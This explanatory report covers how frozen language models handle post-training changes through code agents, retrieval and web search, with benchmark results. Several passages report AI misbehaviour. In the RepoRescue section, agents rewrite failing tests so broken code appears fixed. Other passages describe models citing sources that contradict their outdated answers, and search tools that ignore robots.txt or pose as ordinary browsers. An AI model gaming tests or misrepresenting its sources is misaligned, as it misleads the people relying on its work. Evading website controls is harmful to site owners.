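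Some failures show how strongly a model can favour what it learned in training. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had to demonstrate NumPy's new `unique_values` function, it called the old `unique` function and used `unique_values` as the variable name for the result. In another program, it called a new SciPy function for numerical integration correctly but misspelled the method name "genz-malik" as "genz-malek".

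These numbers are a poor guide to current systems, because a model needed a cutoff in 2023 or earlier to qualify for the test. Ten of the eleven were open models with between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini, the strongest, used the update in 98.61% of its programs when it had the documentation, and 76.63% of those ran. In the best setting, 47.9% of the crashes came from syntax errors and other mistakes unrelated to the update, which a model better at programming would avoid. But a program that runs may still give the wrong result, and the executable rate doesn't reflect those errors.

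*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, VersiBCB, in which a program must pass all its unit tests (small automatic checks of its results) under a fixed combination of library versions. DeepSeek-V3 solved 23.88% of these tasks when it wrote the program from scratch and 66.17% when it adapted a working program written for different versions. GPT-4.1 mini solved 27.76% and 53.29%. An old program already contains the method and most of the details, so the model has to change only the parts that don't work with the required versions. This is encouraging for using ageing models in maintenance, where a working older program usually exists.

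Some code that passed the tests still used deprecated functions. On 82 tasks involving such functions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters successfully adapted 64.63% of the programs if deprecated functions were acceptable, but only 42.68% if they weren't. About a third of its successes therefore relied on functions that might be removed in a later version.

Retrieving documentation and code examples helped the same small model very little. Its success rate rose from 14.63% to 15.22% for new programs and from 42.51% to 44.01% for adapted ones. One task required two statistics, skewness and kurtosis, but the model calculated skewness twice, probably because the retrieved text misled it. The retrieved material has to explain how to handle the software change, and general documentation may not do that.

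A list of which functions replaced which is far more useful. In *KCoEvo*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped functions in one library version to their counterparts in another, and gave models the part of the map that concerned the code they had to update. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 59.52 to 96.83 out of 100 on moves between major versions, and from 9.26 to 75.00 on moves from a minor version to a major one. The scoring checked whether the right function appeared with the right parameters instead of running tests, and the map nearly gives the answer. But the size of the gains suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the replacement, and that models can usually apply it once they are given it.

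### When the retrieved code is itself old

Programming assistants also retrieve code from the project they are working on. If their index of the project is out of date, they may retrieve an old version of a function. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*. They found 17 changes to the parameters of helper functions in five Python projects, including the web framework Flask. For each change, two models had to complete a short piece of code that called the helper. The prompt included the current version of the helper, the previous version, both or neither, and didn't indicate which version was current.

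With only the old version of the helper code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote an outdated call in 15 of 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. With only the current version, neither model wrote any outdated calls, and Qwen completed all 17 cases correctly while GPT-4.1 mini completed 15. Qwen's perfect score means little, because the researchers had already removed the cases it couldn't solve with the current version. With no helper code, each model got one case right and made no outdated calls.

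The success rate with old code was therefore much lower than with current code but hardly lower than with no helper code. Qwen completed no cases correctly with the old code and GPT-4.1 mini completed one. Without helper code, the models mostly guessed and wrote calls that matched neither version, whereas with old code they wrote plausible calls that would have been correct before the change, and a reviewer is less likely to catch that kind of error.

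Showing both versions, in either order, reduced the outdated calls to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1 mini. In practice, finding the current version therefore matters more than ranking it first. Labels might also help, since strong models in earlier trials by Weng and colleagues ignored misleading material when the task named the intended library or version.

Seventeen cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. The researchers also deliberately made the retrieved code the only evidence about the project, whereas an assistant in normal use would see other files and perhaps tests. The finding still shows that retrieval updates a frozen model only as far as the retrieved text is up to date.

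### What an agent can learn from the computer it works on

Everything so far concerns models that write their code in one go. An agent that can run commands can also get current information without a search engine. It can check which version of a library is installed (for SciPy, `pip show scipy` prints it). It can read the installed package, since Python libraries usually come as readable source code with built-in documentation. It can also run its program and read any error messages.

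In the w3lib case, the error message would identify `base_url` as an unexpected parameter. An agent could then print the function's parameter list, find `baseurl`, correct the call and run the program again. It would need debugging skill, which doesn't go out of date, but no knowledge from after its training. Error messages are often this specific, which the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives as one reason why programming suits agents that learn from feedback.

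Installed files also have an advantage over web documentation because they match the exact version that will run the code. Le-Anh and colleagues compared the two sources on their tasks with older libraries. Their system searched the installed libraries' source code and added the relevant parts to the prompt, but the models couldn't run anything before answering. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 31.54% of the tasks with no information about the libraries, 35.55% with official documentation and 37.65% with source code. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 26.65%, 30.76% and 32.97%.

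These gains of about 6 points are modest because most of the failures had other causes. Le-Anh and colleagues counted 737 failures across the tests with no library information. In 413 of them, the program ran but a test rejected its result, and this number rose to 420 with source code. Source code helped most with undefined-name failures, which fell from 26 to 4. An agent that could run its programs would detect such crashes and could try again, but it would need a test to detect a wrong result.

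Feedback from the computer therefore works best for changes that cause errors. A removed function or renamed parameter stops the program with an error that identifies the offending call. In the study by Weng and colleagues, 22 of the 28 outdated calls would also have failed at once, because the model had left out an argument that the helper now required. But a changed default or a better new function produces no error message, so an agent has no reason to check an old call that still works. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent writes hundreds of calls in a single file and consults documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge.

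The way Wu and colleagues built VersiBCB offers some evidence that agents can make such repairs. They ran working programs under other library versions until something broke. An agent with access to source code, documentation and test results then found the outdated calls and rewrote them. This shows that the method can work on real version changes, but not how often. The benchmark includes only cases with a solution that ran, so any repairs the agent failed to complete would be missing.

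*RepoRescue* (2026) gives agents a harder and more realistic task: repairing whole projects that once worked but fail on a modern system. The agent gets no description of the problem and may change only the project's source code. According to *RepoRescue*, changes in Python, changes in several libraries and outdated tests often combine to cause these failures, which seldom result from one replaced function alone. Fixing the first error may therefore just expose the next. An agent that can rewrite a failing test may also appear to have repaired a program that is still broken. When the researchers prevented agents from editing tests, the behaviour of an agent based on Kimi changed.

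The percentages from single attempts are thus too pessimistic for an agent that can run its code, at least for changes that cause errors. How much running the code helps depends on the project's size and tests. In a small program with good tests, a model from early 2026 could probably handle most of the removed functions and renamed parameters it encountered in 2029 after some extra attempts. It might also fix every crash in a large project with few tests, but still leave wrong results that don't trigger an error message.

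## How does retrieval give a frozen model current information, and what does it depend on?

An agent can learn about changed software from the computer it works on, but the installed files won't show who won the last French election. To find that out, it needs a search engine or a collection of documents gathered after the model's training data ended.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone in 2029 asks a model from early 2026 whether the president of France was ever a government minister. The agent software puts the question in the model's context, along with the current date and a description of a search tool. The model generates either an answer or a request to search. Its weights associate the office with Emmanuel Macron, who was economy minister from 2014 to 2016, so if it doesn't take the date into account, it may answer yes without searching. Some software runs a search for every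 question, so that searching doesn't depend on the model's choice.

If the model does search, it writes a query such as "president of France 2029", and the software sends this to a search engine. The engine searches an index rather than the live web. The index is a catalogue of pages that the engine's crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) have already collected. The engine ranks the matching pages, and the software adds the top results to the context, usually as titles, addresses and short excerpts. If an excerpt isn't enough, the model can request the whole page.

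The context now contains the new president's name, so the model can write a second query that combines the name with "minister", which it could not have done at the start. The loop continues until the model generates an answer or reaches a limit set by the software.

A simpler system searches a fixed collection of documents once per question, using the question itself as the query, and adds the best matches to the prompt. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a system from recent news articles and gave models the top one, three, five or ten results. Searching once is fast and predictable, but it works poorly for the French question. That question doesn't contain the new president's name, so the search may well return pages about Macron's time as a minister, and the model can't search again.

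### The original formula, with two documents

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their formula has the same form as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, with other letters, and describes a system that searches once:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is a passage from the collection. The retriever, which searches the collection, gives each passage a share of the total weight for this question, and p(z|x) is the share for passage *z*. p(y|x,z) is the probability that the language model answers *y* given the question and that passage. The sum runs over the retrieved passages, of which there were five or ten in training, so p(y|x) is the probability of the answer taking all of them into account.

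The retriever consists of two small neural networks. One turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the other turns the question into a list of the same length. The retriever scores a passage by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products. The passage's weight, p(z|x), is proportional to exp(score). If two passages score 5.00 and 4.15, the first gets about 70% of the weight and the second 30%.

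Suppose these two passages answer the question of who heads the United Nations in 2029. One is from 2028 and names António Guterres's successor, and the other is from 2025 and names Guterres. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Passage from 2028 | Passage from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from the retriever | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability that the model names the successor | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Probability that the model names Guterres | 0.03 | 0.90 |

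The formula gives:

p(successor) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.671

p(Guterres) = 0.70 × 0.03 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.291

The remaining 0.038 goes to other answers. The same model would give different probabilities with a different collection. If the collection ended in 2025, the older passage would get all the weight and the model would name Guterres with probability 0.90. Deleting the older passage from the full collection would raise the successor's probability to 0.95.

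Current systems rarely calculate this sum. They usually put several passages into the context together, as Li and colleagues did, and the model compares them as it reads. But the formula shows that a correct answer needs both a search that finds the right passage and a model that uses it.

### Why no weight has to change

Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the document collection alone could update a system's answers. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The same system answered using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. With the matching copy, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders.

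This works because searching and reading are skills, and the reading test by Lazaridou and colleagues suggests that skills go out of date much more slowly than facts. Extracting a name from a news report depends on how English expresses who holds an office, which barely changes in a few years. The document supplies the new fact, and the model only needs to put it in the answer.

The weights still influence the answer. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This influence is useful when the fact learned in training is still true, but if the fact has changed, it can lead the model to give the old answer even when the retrieved page has the current one.

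### How fresh the index is

A search engine can only return pages that its crawlers have already visited, and AI companies add a further delay by reusing stored copies. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured the delay for four companies' search tools in autumn 2026. For about three days, they asked the tools every 45 minutes for public figures that only rise, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain, and compared the answers with their own log.

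Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. When the researchers asked about 90 homepages that change often, 65% of Anthropic's answers relied on pages it had stored more than an hour earlier, and in 7% of cases the stored page was more than a week old. Websites can specify how long others may reuse a copy, but the tools largely ignored these limits.

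An eleven-hour delay is negligible on most subjects for a model whose own knowledge is three years old. It matters for share prices or a warning issued this morning, but hardly ever for a tax rate. These delays come from the companies' stored copies, so a locally run agent that downloads pages itself can avoid them, though it still needs a search engine to discover that a new page exists.

Even after a page downloads successfully, its text may not reach the model. None of the three tools that Chen and colleagues examined most closely could read text that a page adds with JavaScript, a language for programs that run in a browser. xAI's tool read only the first half megabyte of a page, and OpenAI's rejected several common file formats. An agent that controls a real browser avoids the JavaScript problem, but a website may show it a robot check instead of the article.

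A robot check or error page can still arrive with the code 200, which normally means success. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examined this problem in pages that earlier AI systems had cited. When every response with code 200 was treated as the real page, 21.9% of the pages seemed to have lost the passage that supported the claim. Excluding error pages, robot checks and incomplete pages reduced the figure to 5.8%. An agent that doesn't recognise a robot check may likewise conclude that the information isn't there.

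### Who sells access to search

A model on a private computer needs a search service that accepts queries from programs. Few companies maintain an index of the whole web, and those that do can change their terms or withdraw the service.

On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would retire the interfaces that let other companies' programs use its search engine, Bing, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025). Three months later it shut them down for both new and existing customers, though the largest, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, reportedly kept their access, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025).

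Microsoft directed everyone else to Grounding with Bing Search, part of its service for building agents, which PPC Land calculated would cost 40 to 483% more. Dubois explained in *Microsoft Retires Bing Search APIs Today* that the replacement delivers Bing's data as part of a chatbot's response. That is less useful to somebody who wants a plain list of results for a model running on their own machine.

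An agent built in 2024 to search through Bing's interface would have stopped being able to search on 11 August 2025, when Microsoft shut the interface down, even though the agent's weights, hardware and software had not changed. A programmer could easily connect it to another service. But if nobody is allowed to change its software, the agent can lose access to current information on a date the search provider chooses.

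Other companies collect Google's results without its permission and sell them. The best known, SerpApi, sends automated queries to Google and offers the results through its own interface. Google sued SerpApi under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The lock in this case is SearchGuard, a system of checks that Google uses to keep automated programs off its results pages.

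On 20 July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed all of Google's claims but allowed it to revise some, as PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reported. Under the DMCA, a lock counts only if it operates with the copyright owners' authority. According to Search Engine Journal, Google had mentioned its licences for images but had not given their terms, so the judge could not conclude that Google had this authority. But she rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners can sue.

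Google's revised complaint failed in November because Google had not alleged enough for the court to infer that the content was creative enough for copyright protection (Weld, 2026, *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit*). The court did not declare the scraping lawful, and Google had until 30 November to try again (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

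Reddit has had more success with the same law. It sued SerpApi and its alleged customer Perplexity, an AI search company, over posts that appear in Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that another court let most of the case proceed. Reddit had set out specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, which Google had not done for its own licences. The court also compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not other visitors, so the pages can count as locked even though any human can read them.

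The decision matters to buyers of search results as well as sellers, because the court found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed the lock by running the queries. But both rulings decided only whether the complaints describe a valid claim, not whether selling or buying scraped results is illegal. Scraped results are still being supplied for now, though courts could still rule against the practice.

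### Which websites let agents in

Finding a page is of limited use if the website refuses to deliver it. Cloudflare controls much of this access. It handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*. In July 2025 it began blocking known AI crawlers by default and asking the owners of new sites whether to allow them. It also began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets publishers charge AI companies for each page, according to AlternativeTo's *Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default and launches Pay Per Crawl*. The changelog for Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* shows that the company has kept developing the payment scheme.

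The 2025 default is out of date. In July 2026, Cloudflare divided AI traffic into three kinds: search crawlers, which build a search index; training crawlers, which collect training data; and agents, which visit a page on a person's behalf. Blocking training crawlers keeps text out of future models but doesn't affect a frozen one. Blocking agents does affect a frozen model, and so would blocking search crawlers, because pages would disappear from the index.

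In July, Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would, by default, block agents and training crawlers on new sites' pages with advertising. For sites that had chosen to block training, the plan would also have blocked the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, which collect pages for both search and training. Those sites would gradually have disappeared from the main search engines.

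Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* explained that sites that refuse training now move to a setting that still admits those three crawlers for search. For new sites with advertising, the recommended settings block agents on pages with ads. For new sites without advertising, the recommended settings allow search, training and agents. Cloudflare also reported that fewer than 1% of site owners block search crawlers, while 17% restrict training.

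A frozen model can therefore still find almost everything through a search index. It is more likely to be blocked when it tries to open the page, especially on ad-funded news sites, and may then have only the excerpt in the search results.

These controls work best against agents that identify themselves. Websites traditionally refuse crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which lists what a crawler may read but can't enforce it. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's tool requested this file before reading pages, but they saw no such request from OpenAI's or xAI's. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to visits started by a user. xAI's tool also identified itself as an ordinary browser, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100 requests, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a website that blocked data centres would have missed most of them.

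Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI assistant that accesses its shop, and on 1 December 2026 a judge allowed part of the case to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

### Running a search engine at home

Anyone who doesn't want to depend on a search company can host part of the process themselves. Free programs such as SearXNG forward a query to several public search engines and merge the results. They don't require a paid account, but the results still come from those engines, which can block the program as they block other automated traffic.

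Building an independent index is practical for a limited subject. Li and colleagues collected each day's articles from 29 news sites through RSS feeds, which are lists of new articles that publishers provide for programs to read. A similar system could follow a few hundred government sites or software projects. It could not cover the whole web, and it would miss any page that its owner had not expected to matter. A private crawler may also be blocked more often than Google's, because Cloudflare's bot protection by default blocks crawlers that Cloudflare has not verified.

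Whoever runs an index also has to deal with old versions. Li and colleagues note that extending their collection from one day to ten brought in more outdated and irrelevant material, which made the right article harder to find. For stores of individual facts, *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that removes superseded entries before the model reads the results. Two entries that differ only in a number look almost identical to a retriever, so the system relies on the order in which they arrived. Labels such as "outdated" make the problem look easier than it is, and removing them from an earlier test lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval by up to 14 percentage points.

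A machine without a network connection can retrieve from a downloaded archive. The Wikipedia copy that Lewis and colleagues used had 21 million passages of 100 words, or about 13 gigabytes of plain text. The retriever's vectors need about 65 gigabytes more in their standard form, so both fit on an ordinary laptop. Someone can bring a newer copy on a portable disk, which extends the system's knowledge of the subjects in the archive to that copy's date.

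An archive has an advantage over the live web because it keeps pages that websites later delete. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* reports that 16.0% of the cited addresses no longer delivered the cited content. But an archive contains nothing from after its download date, and an encyclopedia leaves out most of what a specialist needs, such as the current text of a local regulation or last week's notice from a software maker.

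### When the ranking model is also frozen

Commercial search engines can update their ranking systems without users having to do anything. A retriever on a private computer may be as frozen as the language model it works with, which could cause problems when new words come into use.

The risk depends on how the retriever works. BM25, a method that predates neural networks in search, looks for words shared by the query and the document, and gives more weight to rare ones. In a simplified version, a word's weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million articles, a name that occurs in ten of them has a weight of 11.5, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. BM25 calculates these weights from the collection itself, so the name of a product launched in 2028 gets a suitable weight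 as soon as the articles about it are indexed.

A neural retriever like the one in the formula compares texts by meaning, and it learned those meanings from text of a certain period. The word "COVID-19" was not in the training data of a network trained in 2018. The network would split the word into fragments and represent it using what it had learned about them, none of which concerned the disease. The surrounding words may still lead it to the right article, but a query made up mostly of the new term is likely to retrieve the wrong ones.

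Neural retrievers find passages that express the same idea in different words. In tests by Lewis and colleagues, their system answered 44.0% of one set of ordinary questions correctly with the neural retriever and 31.8% with BM25. On fact-checking claims, which often depend on names, BM25 did slightly better, with 75.1% against 74.5%. These tests didn't measure ageing. The test that swapped Wikipedia copies comes a little closer to doing so, and the retriever worked about equally well with copies from both dates, but the questions were about presidents and prime ministers, whose titles had not changed.

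Combining the two methods therefore makes sense for a local system that has to last for years. Replacing the neural retriever later doesn't require changing the language model, but it usually requires recalculating the numbers for every passage in the collection.

The language model's vocabulary causes a similar problem, because the model writes the search queries. If an agency or a program has a new name in 2029, the model will search for the old one. A page that mentions both names solves this if the system can search more than once, since the model can then use the new name in its next query.

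### Could anyone cut off a local model's search?

A company that hosts a model can switch off its search tool. When a model runs on a user's own computer, only the search services and websites it contacts can refuse its requests, and they don't know which model wrote a query, or whether a model wrote it at all. They can require an account, raise their prices or block suspicious traffic, but if an agent opens a few dozen pages a day in a normal browser on a home connection, its traffic looks much like that of the computer's owner.

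Large numbers of automated searches are harder to hide. Thousands of agents searching at once need paid accounts or a supplier that spreads the requests over many addresses, and both cost money. Both also leave records that a search company can examine, and involve companies that are subject to court orders. The Bing shutdown and the lawsuits show that access at this scale can become more expensive or disappear at short notice. Technical barriers also have an effect. Search Engine Roundtable observes that Google seems to be stopping many scrapers by other means while its lawsuit stalls.

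None of this would stop a determined person from giving a model current public information. They can search in a browser and paste the page into the context, or download an archive. Preventing that would require blocking the person's own access to the web, as well as the model's. Restrictions on search could make it slower and more expensive to supply a locally run model with current information, mainly for work that needs thousands of searches or facts from the last few hours, but they are not a realistic way to keep its knowledge at its training date.

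## How much accuracy does retrieval restore, and why does it sometimes fail?

When a search finds the right page, it restores most of the accuracy a frozen model has lost. On simple questions about facts that changed after their training, several open-weight models now give the current answer about nine times out of ten. The remaining errors occur mainly because the model does not search, finds an outdated page, does not open the page it finds, or reads the new answer and still gives the old one.

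### What search adds

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any of the developers had reported. The facts included drug labels, company revenues, sports transfers, deaths, changes of senior executives and chemicals newly classified as carcinogens. Each had an old and a current value, so outdated answers were easy to tell from other mistakes.

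The main test covered 223 of these facts and six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and five open-weight models. One of the open-weight models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made seven setups. For each fact, every model received the same ten search results, whatever query it wrote, and could open the pages. If the search engine's top ten didn't include the correct page, which happened for 62 facts, the researchers added it. The test therefore shows what models do when the correct page is among their search results.

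Some prompts asked an open question, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for. Others gave a statement containing either the old or the current value and asked whether it was accurate. The percentages for these two tasks exclude replies where the model declined to answer. The last column covers every kind of prompt in the study.

| Model | Claims judged correctly, no search | Claims judged correctly, with search | Open questions, with search | Searched but opened no page |
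|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% | 92.4% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 77.2% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 47.6% | 77.5% | 89.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 85.4% | 85.8% | 76.0% |

Without search, the models were about as accurate as a coin toss at judging claims. Search raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points and made them decline less often. gpt-oss-120b gave 128 correct verdicts without search and 394 with it.

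Refusals also affect the comparison between models. gpt-oss-20b has the highest percentage on open questions, but it got only 165 facts right, or about 74% of the total. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got 201 right, or about 90%.

With the same search results, gpt-oss-120b and Luna were about equally accurate when they answered, although gpt-oss-120b declined more often. The stated knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-120b is mid-2024, at least a year and a half before any of these facts changed, while Luna's is February 2026. The result is encouraging for the use of old models and fits the earlier evidence that the ability to read a document goes out of date slowly.

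Even with retrieval, models make more errors on harder questions. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on questions that require several steps, including some that experts had revised until leading models consistently failed. Search raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 48.6% to 70.1% and that of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b from 13.9% to 34.7%. Both gained about 21 points, but gpt-oss-120b still got almost two thirds of the questions wrong.

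### When the model doesn't search

Most agent software lets the model decide whether to search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured how often models make the right decision, using 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, such as who currently runs a certain company. The models could search up to twice but were not told to. In the latest tests, from August 2026, four commercial models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

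GPT-5 did best, with 71.4% of its answers correct. It didn't run a search on 7.9% of the questions, and these missed searches account for more than a quarter of its errors. The questions contained cues such as "currently", so models may search less often when nothing in the wording suggests that a fact may have changed.

A model's stated confidence is a poor way to decide whether an answer needs another search. Kale asked the models how confident they were in their answers to questions about older facts and compared this with how often they were right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average gap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.08 without search and 0.21 with it. Search made the answers more accurate, but it also made the models even more overconfident.

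A model's internal activity may be a better guide to when it needs a tool. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier that reads this activity can predict that need well, but the model's own decisions don't reliably follow the signal. The models in that study mostly erred by calling tools they didn't need. Too many searches can also reduce accuracy. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then declined.

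A simple remedy is to have the software search for every question. Kale tried this by sending each question to Google and giving the model a summary of the titles and excerpts from the top two results. Accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points, to between 85% and 91%. The models had previously skipped the search on at most 12.5% of the questions, so most of the improvement must have come from better queries or a better search engine.

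### When the search finds an outdated page

Websites keep old articles online after the facts change, and a search engine may rank them above newer ones. Kale examined answers that were wrong even though the model had searched for current information. Poor queries caused about 39 to 47% of these failures, and outdated or otherwise inadequate sources caused 40 to 53%. Only 7 to 16% were cases where the model found the right information but failed to use it. One model, for example, read a list of Olympic host cities and named Tokyo as the latest summer host instead of Paris.

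Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied outdated pages on a larger scale in *HoH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and generated 96,124 questions from those facts. They then built a search engine containing both the old and current versions of the articles.

Its top five results included a current document for 87.1% of the questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Ranking older documents lower cut the share of questions with an outdated document to 49.5%, but it also cut the share with a current one to 70.2%. Some older articles still contain the current answer, so penalizing age removes useful pages as well as outdated ones.

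*HoH* also tested how an outdated passage affects a model's answers. In the table below, each model received one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant ones, then the same three with an outdated passage added. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong or misleading ones, and replies that admit uncertainty count as zero.

| Model | Score without the outdated passage | Score with it | Wrong or misleading answers |
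|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 88.7 | 66.2 | rose from 4.3% to 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.5 | 49.1 | rose from 4.9% to 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 73.1 | 33.8 | rose from 4.1% to 19.9% |

The prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and included an instruction to rely on the most recent information. The order of the passages still had a large effect, and the best order differed between models. The largest model scored 78.6 with the newest passage first and 54.4 with the oldest first, whereas Qwen scored 4.9 with the newest first and 48.3 with the oldest first. When the search returned only outdated passages, the models gave more wrong answers than when it returned nothing relevant, because they were less likely to express uncertainty.

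These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better on this test. But Hu and colleagues argue that the test makes the problem look too easy, because almost all the misleading passages are older than the correct one, so a model can succeed by always choosing the newest. On the web, a newer page may repeat an old claim or answer a slightly different question. For example, a 2026 article about which performer has won the most Album of the Year awards can look like an update to an older page about who has won the most in any role, including sound engineer.

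Hu and colleagues studied why models fail on real questions. They checked whether each failed search had found the necessary evidence, then reran the model with only the correct documents and, if it succeeded, once more with the other documents added. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate models, failed mainly because conflicting documents kept them from using evidence they could otherwise use.

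This seems to contradict Kale's finding that models seldom misuse good evidence. The results probably differ because Kale's questions each required a single fact that one good search could find, while Hu and colleagues' questions required models to gather and compare several documents.

### When the model doesn't open the page

In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Using OpenAI's own search tool, the model searched PayPal's website once for Chriss's name and got 18 results, but opened none of them. It then wrongly confirmed that Chriss was chief executive and cited PayPal's site.

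Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases when it used OpenAI's search tool, but in only 9.9% when it used the researchers' list of ten results. The weights were the same in both setups, so whether a model reads its sources depends partly on the software around it.

Across the seven setups with identical results, 6.4% of the answers based on excerpts alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those for which the model opened and cited a page. This is partly because the weaker models opened fewer pages, but a further experiment suggests that reading the page also matters. The researchers took 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs and put the right Wikipedia page directly in the prompt. Gemma accepted none of the claims, whereas it had accepted 14 when it had to find the page in the search results. It had not opened a page in any of those 14 cases.

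How often excerpts contain the current answer depends on the subject. At least one excerpt did for 90% of the company finance facts but only 8% of the drug label changes, which usually appear deep in long documents. For sports transfers, 72% of the result lists showed the new club in an excerpt and 70% showed the old one, so many lists must have shown both. In these cases, open-weight models gave an outdated club 20.2% of the time when they relied on excerpts and 2.1% of the time when they cited a page they had opened.

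A model can cite a source without using it. When models answered an open question and cited a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. A user who opened the cited pages would therefore catch most of these outdated answers.

### When the model reads the new answer but gives the old one

The last kind of failure involves a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a document and the weights, conflicts between two documents, and conflicts within the weights, which can make a model answer the same question differently when it is reworded. A frozen model that searches the web may have all three at once.

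Early experiments gave different results for how often models follow a document that contradicts their weights. In a 2021 study, models kept the answer from their weights in 47% of cases, while in a 2024 study they followed the document in 96%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The first study replaced a name in an existing passage, whereas the second used fluent text written to support the new answer. Real news reports are more like the second kind of evidence, so models should be more likely to follow them.

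*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to change a model's answer when the facts change over time or are in dispute. This is probably because the training text contains several answers to the same question. These are also the facts for which a frozen model most needs documents.

A model can give an outdated answer even when its weights contain a newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found this in four open-weight models asked who held a particular position. Adding a date to the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61 to 81% of the cases where the researchers could show that the model had learned it. Giving the model today's date is therefore worthwhile.

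Walters and colleagues looked inside three open-weight models to see how an old answer can persist. A language model computes each prediction in a series of layers, and each layer adjusts the result of the one before. A technique called the logit lens converts each layer's result into scores for the possible next words, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

In one test, researchers gave Qwen3-8B a prompt that listed facts about the footballer Anthony Gordon, including the outdated claim that he played for Newcastle United, and asked for his current club. They ran the prompt with and without his current Wikipedia page, which named Barcelona. Adding the page raised Barcelona's score, measured just before the model's final layer, by 15.59 points and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, which was enough to change the answer from Newcastle to Barcelona.

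When Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club typically scored higher than the old one at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. In Gemma, the old club's score rose first and stayed higher. The page still raised the new club's score in these failures, but by less than in the successes, and it hardly reduced the old club's score.

This test favored the old club because the prompt gave it as the answer, as a user with outdated information might. The analysis also covers only sports transfers and doesn't prove that the changes in score caused the errors.

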